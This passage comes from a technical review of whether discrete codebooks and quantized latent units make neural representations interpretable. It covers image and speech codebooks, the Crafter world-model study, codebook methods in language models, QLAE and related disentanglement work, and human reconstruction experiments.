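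The paper's claims about compression are also doubtful. Lu and colleagues report that a version with an 8 × 8 grid matched the best VQ model on two measures of image quality while using 10 to 30 times fewer bits. By their own formula, that version needs at least 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 bits, compared with about 3,360 for the VQ model, so it uses at most about 1.6 times fewer bits.

### Whether fuller use makes entries more readable

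Most of this work measures reconstruction quality, and none of the experiments above shows that using more codebook entries makes each one easier to understand. The most suggestive results come from Łańcucki and colleagues, who put a codebook inside a speech recogniser and compared several ways of training it. "Normalised" in the table means the network rescaled the encoder's outputs before the lookup.

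| Training method | Perplexity | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 16.9% |
| Normalised | 16.5 | 17.6% |
| Normalised, faster codebook learning | 151 | 13.1% |
| Normalised, running averages | 61.8 | 10.5% |
| Normalised, codebook rebuilt | 393 | 10.4% |
| Normalised, codebook rebuilt, faster learning | 574 | 9.8% |

Errors generally fell as perplexity rose, but running averages gave a lower error with 62 effective entries than faster learning did with 151. More importantly, the recogniser was trained on phoneme labels, and its later layers could combine entries in any way. A lower error rate therefore shows that more information about phonemes got through the codebook, but it doesn't show that single entries matched single phonemes.

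Mentzer and colleagues looked at individual entries more directly. Their two models produced images of similar quality, but the one with a learned codebook used 81% of its entries, while the FSQ model used 100%. They filled whole grids with a single entry, decoded random mixtures, and joined the top half of one image's code to the bottom half of another's. They found no evidence in either model that an entry stood for a fixed visual concept, and concluded that the image depends on combinations of entries and on the decoder. The study was small and relied on looking at pictures, but it gives no sign that the more fully used codebook was more readable.

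A model can also use every codebook entry even when its encoder's outputs vary in only a few directions. In *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026) examined a speech model that used all of its 4,096 entries. Its encoder's outputs had 512 dimensions, but four principal components accounted for 99% of their variance. Autoencoders learn the directions of greatest variance first, and switching on the codebook too early stops the lower-variance directions from developing. Starting training without the codebook raised the number of effective dimensions to between 17 and 19 in models with larger codebooks, and improved sound quality. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the entries became easier to interpret.

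How well entries match phonemes is more clearly linked to the size of the codebook than to the share of entries in use. *Chunk Based Speech Pre-training with High Resolution Finite Scalar Quantization* (2025) found that entries matched phonemes more consistently as the codebook grew. *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders* (2026) shows a drawback of larger sets, using speech units obtained by clustering. In Hindi, the average purity of a unit, meaning how consistently it accompanied one phoneme, rose from 0.29 with the smallest set of units to 0.52 with the largest. But the share of a phoneme's occurrences that fell into its most common unit dropped from 0.13 to 0.05. Units became easier to label, but finding a phoneme's occurrences meant checking many more of them. Similarly, DCI-D can be high and MIG low for a code that spreads one factor over several latent units.

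Statistics on how codebook entries are used cannot replace a comparison with known categories. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) tested the speech compression system Mimi on recordings of over 50 people reading the same sentences. At matching moments, the choice of entry had an entropy of about 4 bits, far below the maximum of 11 bits for 2,048 entries, so different speakers tended to produce the same entries. According to the paper, this alone does not establish a phonetic pattern, and it measures the match between entries and phonemes separately. Outside speech, such categories are often missing, and *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) found no consistent meaning for most entries in a network that predicts a game world.

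## What single codebook entries stand for

To find out what a single codebook entry means, researchers have to collect the inputs that map to it and look for what those inputs have in common. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues did this in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*. Several earlier papers had suggested that discrete codes make a network easier to interpret, but few had measured whether they do.

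### A test in the game Crafter

*From Laws to Motivation* (2024) uses Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which a player explores a grid of grass, water and stone, gathers resources and makes tools. The player sees a 64 × 64 colour image of the map and the items collected so far.

The player in this study was IRIS, an agent that Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*. IRIS learns a model of its game and trains inside that model. An autoencoder turns each image into codebook entries, and a second network predicts the next image's entries from earlier entries and the agent's actions. If each entry stood for one kind of object, a person could read the second network's output directly and see, for example, that it predicted water ahead.

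The test had five steps.

1. Eaton and colleagues trained IRIS with a codebook of 512 entries, then recorded 127,434 transitions (an image, the agent's action and the next image) over 714 episodes of play.
2. For every entry selected in an image, they made a heatmap of the image regions most closely tied to it. They used Grad-CAM, a method that scores regions from a network's activations and gradients, and masked the other entries.
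3. They cropped the image to the regions with high scores and discarded very small ones.
4. ResNet50, an image classifier trained on photographs, converted each crop into a vector. An entry's consistency was the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and their mean. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
5. They repeated the calculation on random crops for comparison.

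In 90% of the heatmaps, every value was zero. The remaining 205,231 heatmaps covered 477 entries, most of which were barely more consistent than random crops. A handful were much more consistent. One corresponded to the numbers in the player's inventory, and others to grass, water or stone, but even these had exceptions. Eaton and colleagues also plotted the ten most consistent entries with at least 500 crops. Only a few formed tight clusters, and some formed several, which suggests that those entries had more than one meaning.

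Because the meaning might lie in combinations, they also looked for entries that often appeared together. The pair with the most overlap appeared together 18% as often as its two entries appeared individually, on average. Its crops were very consistent, but they all came from a single episode, in which successive images look alike anyway. This pair and the next most overlapping pair each appeared in only about 0.1% of images.

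Eaton and colleagues attribute the result to the training loss. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) lists three terms for the IRIS autoencoder: the pixel error, the perceptual difference between the image and its reconstruction, and the commitment term. All three can be low even if several entries jointly encode a tree and each also helps to encode other things. The encoder is also deep enough for the vector at each grid position to depend on the whole image, so the entry chosen for a position need not describe that part of the image.

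### How far the Crafter result reaches

The study shows that making a code discrete is not enough to make its entries readable. It covers only one agent in one game, and its measurements could have missed some meanings, so it does not rule out readable entries.

The heatmaps are one weak point because the standard version of Grad-CAM keeps only positive influences, so an empty heatmap doesn't prove that an entry had no effect on the image. Any entry whose meaning was clear mainly in the discarded 90% would look inconsistent.

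The classifier is another weakness, because it learned from photographs and the crops were small pieces of a low-resolution game image. ResNet50's features are also never negative, so even unrelated crops have a positive similarity, which leaves less room for a good entry to stand out from the random baseline. But the published crops for most entries show no common theme, which supports the main finding without the classifier. The best entries might even look better than they are. Crafter's inventory always occupies the same part of the screen, so an entry tied to that location would seem to represent numbers.

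Other image codebooks have a similar problem. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) compared entries with labels for whole objects, their parts and sub-parts, so it did not depend on heatmaps. In all the models, entries matched parts better than wholes or sub-parts, but images containing the same part did not consistently use the same entries.

Some evidence also suggests that the training target matters, as the explanation based on the loss would predict. *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) compares VQGAN, whose codebook is trained to reconstruct images, with VQ-KD, whose codebook is trained to reconstruct the features of an image-understanding network. In the paper's plot of golden retrievers, pirate ships, valleys and sea anemones, VQ-KD's features formed a group for each category, whereas several categories shared each VQGAN entry. A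 plot of four categories can't establish how readable the entries are, but it suggests that reconstructing pixels is part of the problem.

### Codebooks inside language models

A codebook can also be applied to a language model, which passes text through a series of layers. Each layer represents each word, or piece of a word, by a vector of numbers called its activations. These vectors depend on the context as well as the word. A codebook can group words that the model represents similarly, and a person can then interpret an entry by reading the words assigned to it.

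#### Codebook Features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserted codebooks into the layers of trained language models, then continued training to adapt the models to them. Each codebook replaces an activation vector with the sum of the k entries closest to it in direction. With k = 8 and 10,000 entries, this reduces a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers from 16,384 bits to about 91.

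The first test used an artificial language whose hidden structure was known. Its sentences were sequences of two-digit numbers generated by a machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. When an entry associated with a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. The figure for the best single neuron for each state was 70.5%, with its threshold set to detect the state as often as the entries did. Replacing one state's entries with another's also changed the model's predictions to fit the new state, so the entries influenced the output and did not just correlate with it.

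The precision figures come from a codebook model that produced a valid next state only 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the model without codebooks. A different version, which summed 128 entries at a time, reached 95.8%.

In a larger model trained on Wikipedia articles, Tamkin and colleagues found entries for months, years in the 2000s and names beginning with B. Activating entries associated with football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%, although a text counted if it merely contained a keyword such as "goal" or "league". The codebooks lowered next-word accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the accuracy of a model with fewer than half as many parameters.

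Tamkin and colleagues judged readability themselves. They read the text around each activation, picked entries that seemed to have a simple meaning, and wrote search patterns to test them. These entries were over 30% more precise than the best neurons, but the researchers acknowledge that choosing patterns to fit readable entries may have favoured the codebooks. The test also does not estimate what share of all entries a person could read.

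#### CLVQ-VAE

In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged. Their CLVQ-VAE assigns each word's activations to one of 400 entries and learns to reconstruct the activations four layers higher. Its decoder also receives the lower-layer vectors as they were before the lookup, so the entries don't have to encode every detail.

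They compared it with two other ways of finding concepts in activations. Clustering groups similar vectors and treats each group as a concept. A sparse autoencoder represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long learned list. The comparison covered four language models on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, comments as toxic or not, and news articles by topic.

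One test measured how much each concept mattered. Garg and colleagues found the word with the most influence on the model's prediction, looked up its entry c, and removed that direction from the vector x for the whole sentence:

x′ = x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c

For example, if x = (2, 1) and c = (1, 1), then x′ = (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to c. A small classifier trained on the original vectors then predicted the label from x′. CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in accuracy in five of the 12 combinations of model and task. Clustering did so in three, a codebook trained on a single layer in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each.

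The largest drops are hard to interpret. For the model RoBERTa, accuracy on film reviews fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. Removing all information about two equally common labels would have left accuracy at about 50%. At 5.9%, the classifier is wrong almost every time, so the altered vectors still contain information that separates positive reviews from negative ones. The direction clearly affects the classifier's answers, but a fall far below 50% doesn't mean that more information was removed than in a fall to 50%.

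Four language models then rated how well each concept explained a prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the sparse autoencoder 1.80 and clustering 1.68. All four averages are below 2, which the instructions defined as "fair". The language models' ratings agreed strongly for toxic comments but only weakly for reviews and news.

Garg and colleagues also tested the entries with people. Fourteen participants saw word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, but not the sentences. Each cloud showed the words assigned to the same entry or cluster as the sentence's most influential word. Participants guessed whether the model had classified the sentence as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

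The sample included about as many wrong predictions as right ones, and the clouds could help explain the errors. One review praised an actor's impression of Marlon Brando's character in *The Godfather*, but the model classified it as negative. The cloud contained words such as "fake", "parody" and "ripped", which suggests that the model associated imitation with criticism.

This is better evidence of readability than the researchers' own inspection, but the study was small. All the participants judged the same 19 sentences and mostly agreed, so their 266 answers amount to little more than 19 independent ones. A score of 15 out of 19 (79%) would have a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 94%. Participants also only had to choose between positive and negative, and the only other method they saw was clustering.

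#### Vector Quantized Latent Concepts

Several of the same researchers developed a simpler method, VQLC. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained a codebook of 400 entries on the final layer of an unchanged language model and gave the decoder only the chosen entry. Their main aim was to handle more text than clustering can. With 500,000 activation vectors, VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 GB of memory, while k-means clustering took 7 minutes and 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of vectors, needed 229 GB for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets.

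Yu and colleagues also removed concept directions, but measured the change in the model's confidence. Removing VQLC's directions caused the largest change in 7 of 12 combinations of model and task. Three language models ranked VQLC's explanations against those from the two clustering methods, and VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 combinations.

These two measures gave opposite results for LLaMA. VQLC had the largest effect on confidence in all three tasks but did not rank best in any of them. On news articles, the judges clearly preferred the k-means concepts, although removing those had the smallest effect. A concept's influence on the output is therefore a poor guide to how well its words explain the prediction. The study had no human participants, so it does not show which explanations people would prefer.

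### Codebooks compared with sparse autoencoders

Tamkin and colleagues argued that codebook entries should be easier to interpret than the features of a sparse autoencoder because an entry is either on or off. A feature can be active to any degree, so someone has to decide whether a value of 0.52 means that the property is present. Weak activations may also carry information that is easy to overlook.

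Tamkin and colleagues also noted that one entry can have several meanings, and that a graded property such as sentiment may need several entries. Their method also changes the language model, so its entries explain the changed model rather than the original. CLVQ-VAE and VQLC avoid this problem. These two later studies also tested sparse autoencoders, which Tamkin and colleagues did not.

In 10 of the 12 cases in the accuracy test, CLVQ-VAE caused a larger drop than a sparse autoencoder trained across the same layers. Both exceptions were for the model BERT, one on reviews and one on news. The table shows the confidence changes that Yu and colleagues measured for two other models. "Top feature" means removing the average direction of words that share the same strongest feature. "Five features off" means setting the five strongest features to zero.

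| Model and task | VQLC | Top feature | Five features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

VQLC had the largest effect in four of the six rows, but the comparison favours it. Yu and colleagues trained each codebook on text from the task but used ready-made sparse autoencoders. The test also favours methods that put most of the information about a label into one direction, because it removes one direction. Sparse autoencoders are meant to divide information among features, which might make each feature easier to read even if removing one has little effect.

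Only the CLVQ-VAE study compared readability directly, using ratings by language models. The average ratings differed by 0.09 on a three-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.88 for each method. Neither study showed people the sparse autoencoder's features, so the claim that discrete entries are easier for people to read remains largely untested.

### Why the language results look better

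The Crafter study and the language studies judged readability in different ways.

| Study | Who or what judged the entries | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Eaton and colleagues | The researchers and an image classifier | Random crops |
| Tamkin and colleagues | The researchers, using search patterns | Single neurons |
| Garg and colleagues | Four language models and 14 people | Clustering; also sparse autoencoders for the language models |
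| Yu and colleagues | Three language models | Clustering |

The Crafter test was stricter than the word-cloud test. In Crafter, an entry had to pick out similar image content every time, whereas in the word-cloud test it only had to contain more praise than criticism, or the reverse. A loose mixture of admiring words about acting, music and plot would pass the word-cloud test, but a comparable mixture of objects would have failed in Crafter.

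The codebooks were also learned from different kinds of data. IRIS learned its entries from pixels, while BERT and RoBERTa process words, whose meanings readers already know. BERT and RoBERTa had also been trained on the classification tasks, so their activations already reflected the labels that participants and judges had to recognise. In RoBERTa, for example, the word "entertainment" was assigned to one entry in a negative review and to another in a positive review. Of all the words assigned to the first entry, 91% came from negative reviews, and of those assigned to the second, 97% came from positive reviews. These entries seem to reflect whether a review is positive or negative at least as much as they reflect the topic of entertainment.

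A codebook on a trained network's activations does not always produce such clear divisions. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) added an eight-entry codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video. Across 48 videos of five activities, including archery, bowling and marching, videos of different activities were assigned largely the same entries in different proportions. When two activities were compared, an entry gave at most 0.117 bits of information about which one the video showed, while telling two equally common activities apart takes 1 bit. Some sharing was unavoidable with only eight entries for everything in the videos. Liu does not claim to know what any of the entries mean.

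## How QLAE gives each latent unit its own small codebook

β-VAE's latent units can be read one at a time, but each can take any value. VQ-VAE's codebook entries are discrete but have no axes to move along. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, combined the two designs. Their quantized-latent autoencoder, QLAE, has a short list of units, and it rounds each unit to the nearest of a few learned numbers. Each unit has its own set of these numbers, which serves as its codebook.

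For Shapes3D, QLAE has 12 units (twice the number of factors) with ten values each. These 120 learned numbers give 10¹² possible codes. The decoder receives only the rounded values, and gradients reach the encoder through VQ-VAE's straight-through shortcut. The loss is the reconstruction error plus VQ-VAE's codebook and commitment terms, both with a weight of only 0.01, which leaves the learned values freer to move. It has no KL term. Because the learned values are ordinary, ordered numbers, a latent traversal works again.

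QLAE also uses strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights of both networks slightly at every training step. A weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss, so training tends to produce simpler networks.

### Why a value should keep the same meaning

Two latent units with five values each use ten numbers to define a grid of 5 × 5 = 25 codes. When training changes one value of the first unit, it moves all five codes that contain that value, one for each value of the second unit. A codebook of 25 two-dimensional vectors needs 50 numbers, and changing one vector moves only one code.

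Suppose a value of the first unit meant "large" alongside some values of the second unit and "small" alongside others. Adjusting that value to improve the large objects would also move the codes for the small ones, and the decoder would need a separate rule for each of the 25 combinations. If each value always means the same thing, the decoder needs only ten rules, one for each value, and weight decay should favour this simpler decoder.

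The grid alone does not guarantee constant meanings. Let a and b be two independent factors, each with five equally common values numbered 0 to 4. A code could store a + b in one unit and a − b in the other, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 4. This code uses all 25 combinations equally often, so its units are independent, and a decoder can recover both factors from it. But each unit depends on both factors, as in the rotated codes of the impossibility theorem. A decoder network would have to undo the circular arithmetic, which is much harder than reading a and b directly.

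QLAE therefore relies on the true factors giving the simplest decoder. Hsu and colleagues present this as a conjecture and say they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

### The InfoMEC scores

The same paper introduces three scores, together called InfoMEC, which are meant to avoid some flaws of the older ones. Two of them use a table like MIG's, which lists the fraction of each factor's entropy that each unit accounts for. They leave out units that hardly vary.

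- Modularity measures whether each unit is informative about only one factor. For each unit, it divides the largest entry by the sum of all that unit's entries, then averages over units.
- Explicitness measures how well a linear model can predict each factor from all the units together.
- Compactness measures whether only one unit is informative about each factor. It is the same calculation as modularity, but for each factor instead of each unit.

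All three scores run from 0 to 1. The invented table of position and size used earlier, which scored 0.81 on DCI-D and 0.40 on MIG, would get 0.90 for modularity and 0.58 for compactness. A code with more active units than factors can't be perfect on both. Hsu and colleagues argue that modularity should take priority in that case.

Leaving out inactive units matters a great deal. On Falcor3D, β-VAE's modularity is 0.71 without them and 0.47 with them.

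### Results on four data sets

Hsu and colleagues trained each method with five seeds per data set, after tuning one setting on two other seeds. The table compares QLAE with a plain autoencoder ("AE") and β-TCVAE.

| Data set | Modularity, AE | Modularity, β-TCVAE | Modularity, QLAE | Compactness, AE | Compactness, β-TCVAE | Compactness, QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
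| MPI3D | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Isaac3D | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

QLAE had the highest modularity of these three methods on every data set, although β-VAE tied with it on Falcor3D. β-TCVAE was more compact on three of the four data sets, by a wide margin on Falcor3D. Hsu and colleagues expected this because they regard the penalty on total correlation as, in effect, a penalty on spreading a factor over several units. QLAE sometimes has to spread a factor. For example, the robotic arm in MPI3D has 40 positions along each of its two movements, so a unit with ten values can't represent either movement alone. But QLAE scored higher than β-TCVAE on all four data sets on DCI's completeness score, which also measures compactness, so the compactness result depends partly on which score is used.

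The explicitness results were more mixed. QLAE scored 0.97 on Isaac3D, compared with 0.70 for β-TCVAE, but on MPI3D it scored 0.63, below the plain autoencoder's 0.72. When a random forest replaced the linear model on MPI3D, QLAE was slightly ahead, so its code contained information that a linear model could not fully use.

All the autoencoders reconstructed images almost perfectly. On Shapes3D, QLAE's signal-to-noise ratio was 4.4 decibels lower than the plain autoencoder's, which means its squared error was about 2.8 times as large. On Isaac3D, QLAE's ratio was 2 decibels higher.

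These benchmarks suit QLAE because their factors, like its latent code, take a limited number of separate values, and their images contain almost no noise. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their method to such data, and call for benchmarks with continuous factors.

### Which parts of the design matter

To test the design, Hsu and colleagues removed one feature at a time. The table gives modularity.

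| Version | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| One codebook shared by all units | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| No weight decay | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| VQ-VAE with weight decay | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Weight decay helped on every data set, most of all on Shapes3D. Hsu and colleagues also tried several strengths of it on the plain autoencoder, but modularity stayed near 0.4, so weight decay alone isn't enough. Separate codebooks helped on three data sets but made no difference on Shapes3D.

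VQ-VAE with weight decay did surprisingly well and even beat QLAE on Falcor3D, but Hsu and colleagues scored it on the index of the chosen codebook entry, not on the 64 coordinates of the vector its decoder receives. On DCI-D, it scored lower than QLAE on all four data sets, and its indices still have no order for a traversal to follow.

#### Shared codebooks and total correlation

Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, object to giving every unit a codebook of the same size. A factor such as shape may need only four values while orientation needs many more, so one size is too large for shape or too small for orientation. Their FactorQVAE shares a single set of numbers among all units, and each unit can use a different part of it. The model chooses values at random, favouring the nearest, and adds FactorVAE's penalty on total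 correlation.

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) also penalises total correlation, but it keeps the grid and uses fixed values, as FSQ does, with 12 evenly spaced levels per unit. A second penalty discourages interactions between units in the decoder. If changing unit i alters the effect of changing unit j on the image, the second derivative ∂²x/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ is not zero, and the penalty grows. Dividing by the total size of all the second derivatives prevents the model from lowering the penalty just by rescaling its units.

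Both papers retrained QLAE. The table shows the modularity they measured, with "QVAE" standing for FactorQVAE without the total correlation penalty.

| Experiment | Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, 2024 | β-TCVAE | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| | QLAE | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| | Tripod | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Baykal and colleagues | QLAE | 0.71 | 0.31 | – | 0.52 |
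| | QVAE | 0.69 | 0.31 | – | 0.51 |
| | FactorQVAE | 0.84 | 0.33 | – | 0.68 |

QLAE's original scores are a poor guide to how a new implementation will perform, since it scored lower in both reruns. With the new networks in the Tripod experiments, it scored below β-TCVAE on Falcor3D. In the experiments by Baykal and colleagues, its modularity on Shapes3D was 0.24 below the original figure, although its DCI-D was higher (0.91 against 0.81). In a traversal from that QLAE, one unit changed orientation and shape together.

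FactorQVAE's advantage came from its penalty on total correlation. The shared codebook does not explain it, since QVAE has one too and scored about the same as QLAE. On MPI3D, FactorQVAE led on DCI-D but had lower modularity than an ordinary β-VAE, which reached 0.39.

Tripod gives the best evidence that coarse values matter. Raising the number of levels per unit from 12 to 144 cut its average modularity from 0.78 to 0.56. Removing the penalty on interactions cut it only to 0.70, and removing the penalty on total correlation only to 0.73. But the researchers had no tested way to choose the number of levels without labels.

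### A guarantee for coarse values

QLAE came without a proof that it recovers the true factors. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) proved a related result about whether unlabelled data can determine continuous factors roughly, for example whether an object is in the left or right part of an image, but not its exact position.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' answer depends on sharp jumps in how common different factor values are. In their example, gravity means that people and most objects are usually either upright or lying down and seldom tilted at 45°, whatever the background, so the density of the tilt angle changes abruptly at certain angles. They call such a jump independent if it occurs at the same value of one factor whatever the values of the others. The factors themselves may still be correlated.

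Jumps in density are useful because a generator can't remove them if it is smooth, one-to-one and has a smooth inverse. Suppose the density rises from 0.2 to 0.6 across a line, and the generator stretches the area around that line to twice its size. The densities become 0.1 and 0.3, so the jump is still there. Such a generator can bend the line, but it can't create a new jump.

For two factors, the independent jumps form a grid of horizontal and vertical lines. The theorem requires at least one line for each factor, no other jumps, and a range of possible factor values that forms a single connected region. It also requires one line in each direction that crosses all the lines in the other direction. An encoder that straightens the bent lines back into such a grid then recovers the true cells:

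1. Every jump in the data comes from a jump in the factors, so the recovered grid consists of the same lines as the original.
2. Lines that cross still cross after a one-to-one mapping, and lines that don't cross stay apart. This shows which lines belong to the same factor.
3. A line between two parallel lines stays between them, so the order of the cells is preserved or exactly reversed.

If horizontal position has jumps at 0.3 and 0.7 and vertical position has a jump at 0.5, the grid has 3 × 2 = 6 cells. The encoder can assign each image to its cell, but it may swap the two factors or reverse their directions.

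#### How this fits with the impossibility theorem

The two theorems are compatible because this one has stronger assumptions and a weaker conclusion. It requires jumps in the factors' density, so it doesn't apply to normally distributed factors. Even when there are jumps, it identifies only which cell the factor values fall in. A smooth mapping can still mix the factors inside a cell, so a unit can follow horizontal position correctly from one cell to the next while also responding to vertical position within each cell.

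The new theorem also needs the mapping to be smooth. Applying the scrambling from the impossibility proof to factors with jumps produces a mapping with sharp corners along the jump lines, which the theorem rules out. Many neural networks are built from functions with corners, so they do not strictly meet this condition.

The theorem also doesn't explain QLAE's results. It applies to continuous factors, but the benchmark factors are discrete. Its cell boundaries come from jumps in the data, whereas QLAE places its values wherever they help reconstruction.

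### Turning the theorem into a training method

Barin Pacela and colleagues tested the idea only on linear mixtures of two factors, where aligning the jumps with the axes recovered the grid. A nonlinear generator also bends the grid, so the encoder has to straighten it as well as align it. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cliff, a method for doing this.

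A finite sample never shows a true jump, so Cliff looks for steep slopes. It rescales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1, then estimates the density by placing a small normal curve on every data point in the batch and averaging the curves. It does this only for single units and pairs of units, because density estimates become unreliable with many dimensions. The loss adds three terms to that of an autoencoder or β-VAE:

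- The first term concentrates each unit's slopes at a few values. It treats the steepness of the density as a distribution and lowers its entropy. A diagonal jump spreads out into a gentle slope when one looks at a single unit, so this term favours jumps along the axes.
- The second term keeps the slopes in the same places. For each pair of units, it compares where the first unit's density is steep at different values of the second and penalises any differences.
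- The third term pulls each unit towards a uniform distribution, which stops all its values from collapsing to a single point.

Barin Pacela and colleagues first tested Cliff on artificial data with two factors and built-in jumps. It reached an MCC of 0.94, slightly above the 0.92 of IOSS, a method with the same aim as the HFS penalty. They then generated images of two coloured balls whose four coordinates had jumps. Cliff scored 0.71, compared with 0.61 for IOSS and 0.38 for a decoder that draws each ball separately and adds the results. Cliff's score on the images was far from perfect even though the data met its main assumption, but MCC also penalises errors within cells, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

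On Shapes3D, which does not clearly have such jumps, Cliff scored 0.80 on DCI-D, compared with 0.70 for β-VAE and 0.71 for HFS. Part of this gain may come from tuning. Barin Pacela and colleagues chose settings by DCI-D, which requires labels. They initially searched 450 combinations for Cliff, abandoning some early, and tried six for β-VAE. They did not compare Cliff with QLAE. In the published traversals, one unit changed only the viewing angle, but another still changed several properties at once.

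### Data without known factors

Neither line of work has yet recovered factors that nobody had listed in advance. The QLAE approach has come closer in robot control. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, trained a modified QLAE on camera images of simulated robots while a second network learned to control the robots. They had no rigorous way to choose the number of units, so they used 12, roughly the number of measurements in a version of the tasks that reports the robot's state directly.

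In latent traversals, one unit changed the angle of the robot's torso and another changed its left hip joint. When the training images had random colours, units for colour seemed separate from units for movement. Batra and Sukhatme offered these traversals as evidence of disentanglement because every disentanglement score they knew of requires the true factors. The controller also handled new colours better than most of the methods it was compared with. This result shows that the code is useful for control, but not that each unit follows one property.

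The evidence from real data for the theory of jumps concerns only its assumption. Barin-Pacela and colleagues plotted the density of two quantities recorded in NASA's archive of planets outside the solar system, the planet's radius and its star's magnitude. The steepest changes in density formed a grid along the two axes. Astronomers had already measured both quantities, so no encoder had to find them.

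## Whether people understand the latent units

In 2021, Ross and colleagues tested directly whether people understand the latent units, because disentanglement scores don't measure this. Participants saw two outputs of the same decoder, such as two handwritten digits, and a slider for each latent unit. They had to move the sliders until the first output matched the second.

### The reconstruction task

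Each question worked as follows.

1. The program took two codes from held-out data and decoded both. One output was the starting point and the other the target, so a perfect match always existed.
2. The participant moved the sliders. The first output changed immediately, and a percentage showed how closely it agreed with the target.
3. The question ended when agreement reached 90%, or 75% for digits. Participants could give up after 30 seconds of active effort (45 seconds for digits).

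People can solve this without understanding the sliders, by moving each one in turn to where the percentage peaks and then repeating the cycle. Someone who knows that one slider controls size and another controls horizontal position can set each of them once. People who understand the sliders should therefore solve more questions, rate them as less difficult and accumulate less error, measured as the difference from the target added up over the time spent.

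Two of the data sets had known factors. One was dSprites. Ross and colleagues made the other, Sinelines, from curves with 64 points each:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the slope and height of a line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of a wave. On both data sets, participants used a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a "true generator", whose sliders controlled the factors directly. If the test is a valid measure of understanding, participants should do much better with the true generator than with the autoencoder.

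Ninety people took part online in the study of these two data sets, but only 30 did the reconstruction task. The other 60 answered questions about static pictures. Another 105 people reconstructed MNIST digits, 15 for each of seven models. In smaller think-aloud sessions, three students worked on the synthetic data and ten on digits.

### Which models people could use

The table gives the average share of questions that people solved and their rating of the difficulty, from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard). All the models had five continuous units.

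| Data | Model | Completion rate | Difficulty | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.15 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| | VAE | 0.51 | 6.2 | 0.40 |
| | True generator | 0.75 | 4.2 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.21 |
| | VAE | 0.63 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| | True generator | 0.83 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Digits | Plain autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 | – |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 | – |
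| | InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 | – |
| | β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.0 | – |
| | Partly labelled β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 3.4 | – |

InfoGAN is an image generator that learns without labels to separate a digit's identity from its style, though the separation is imperfect. The partly labelled model is a β-TCVAE with an extra ten-way unit that holds the digit's label, so a user could pick the right digit and then adjust its style.

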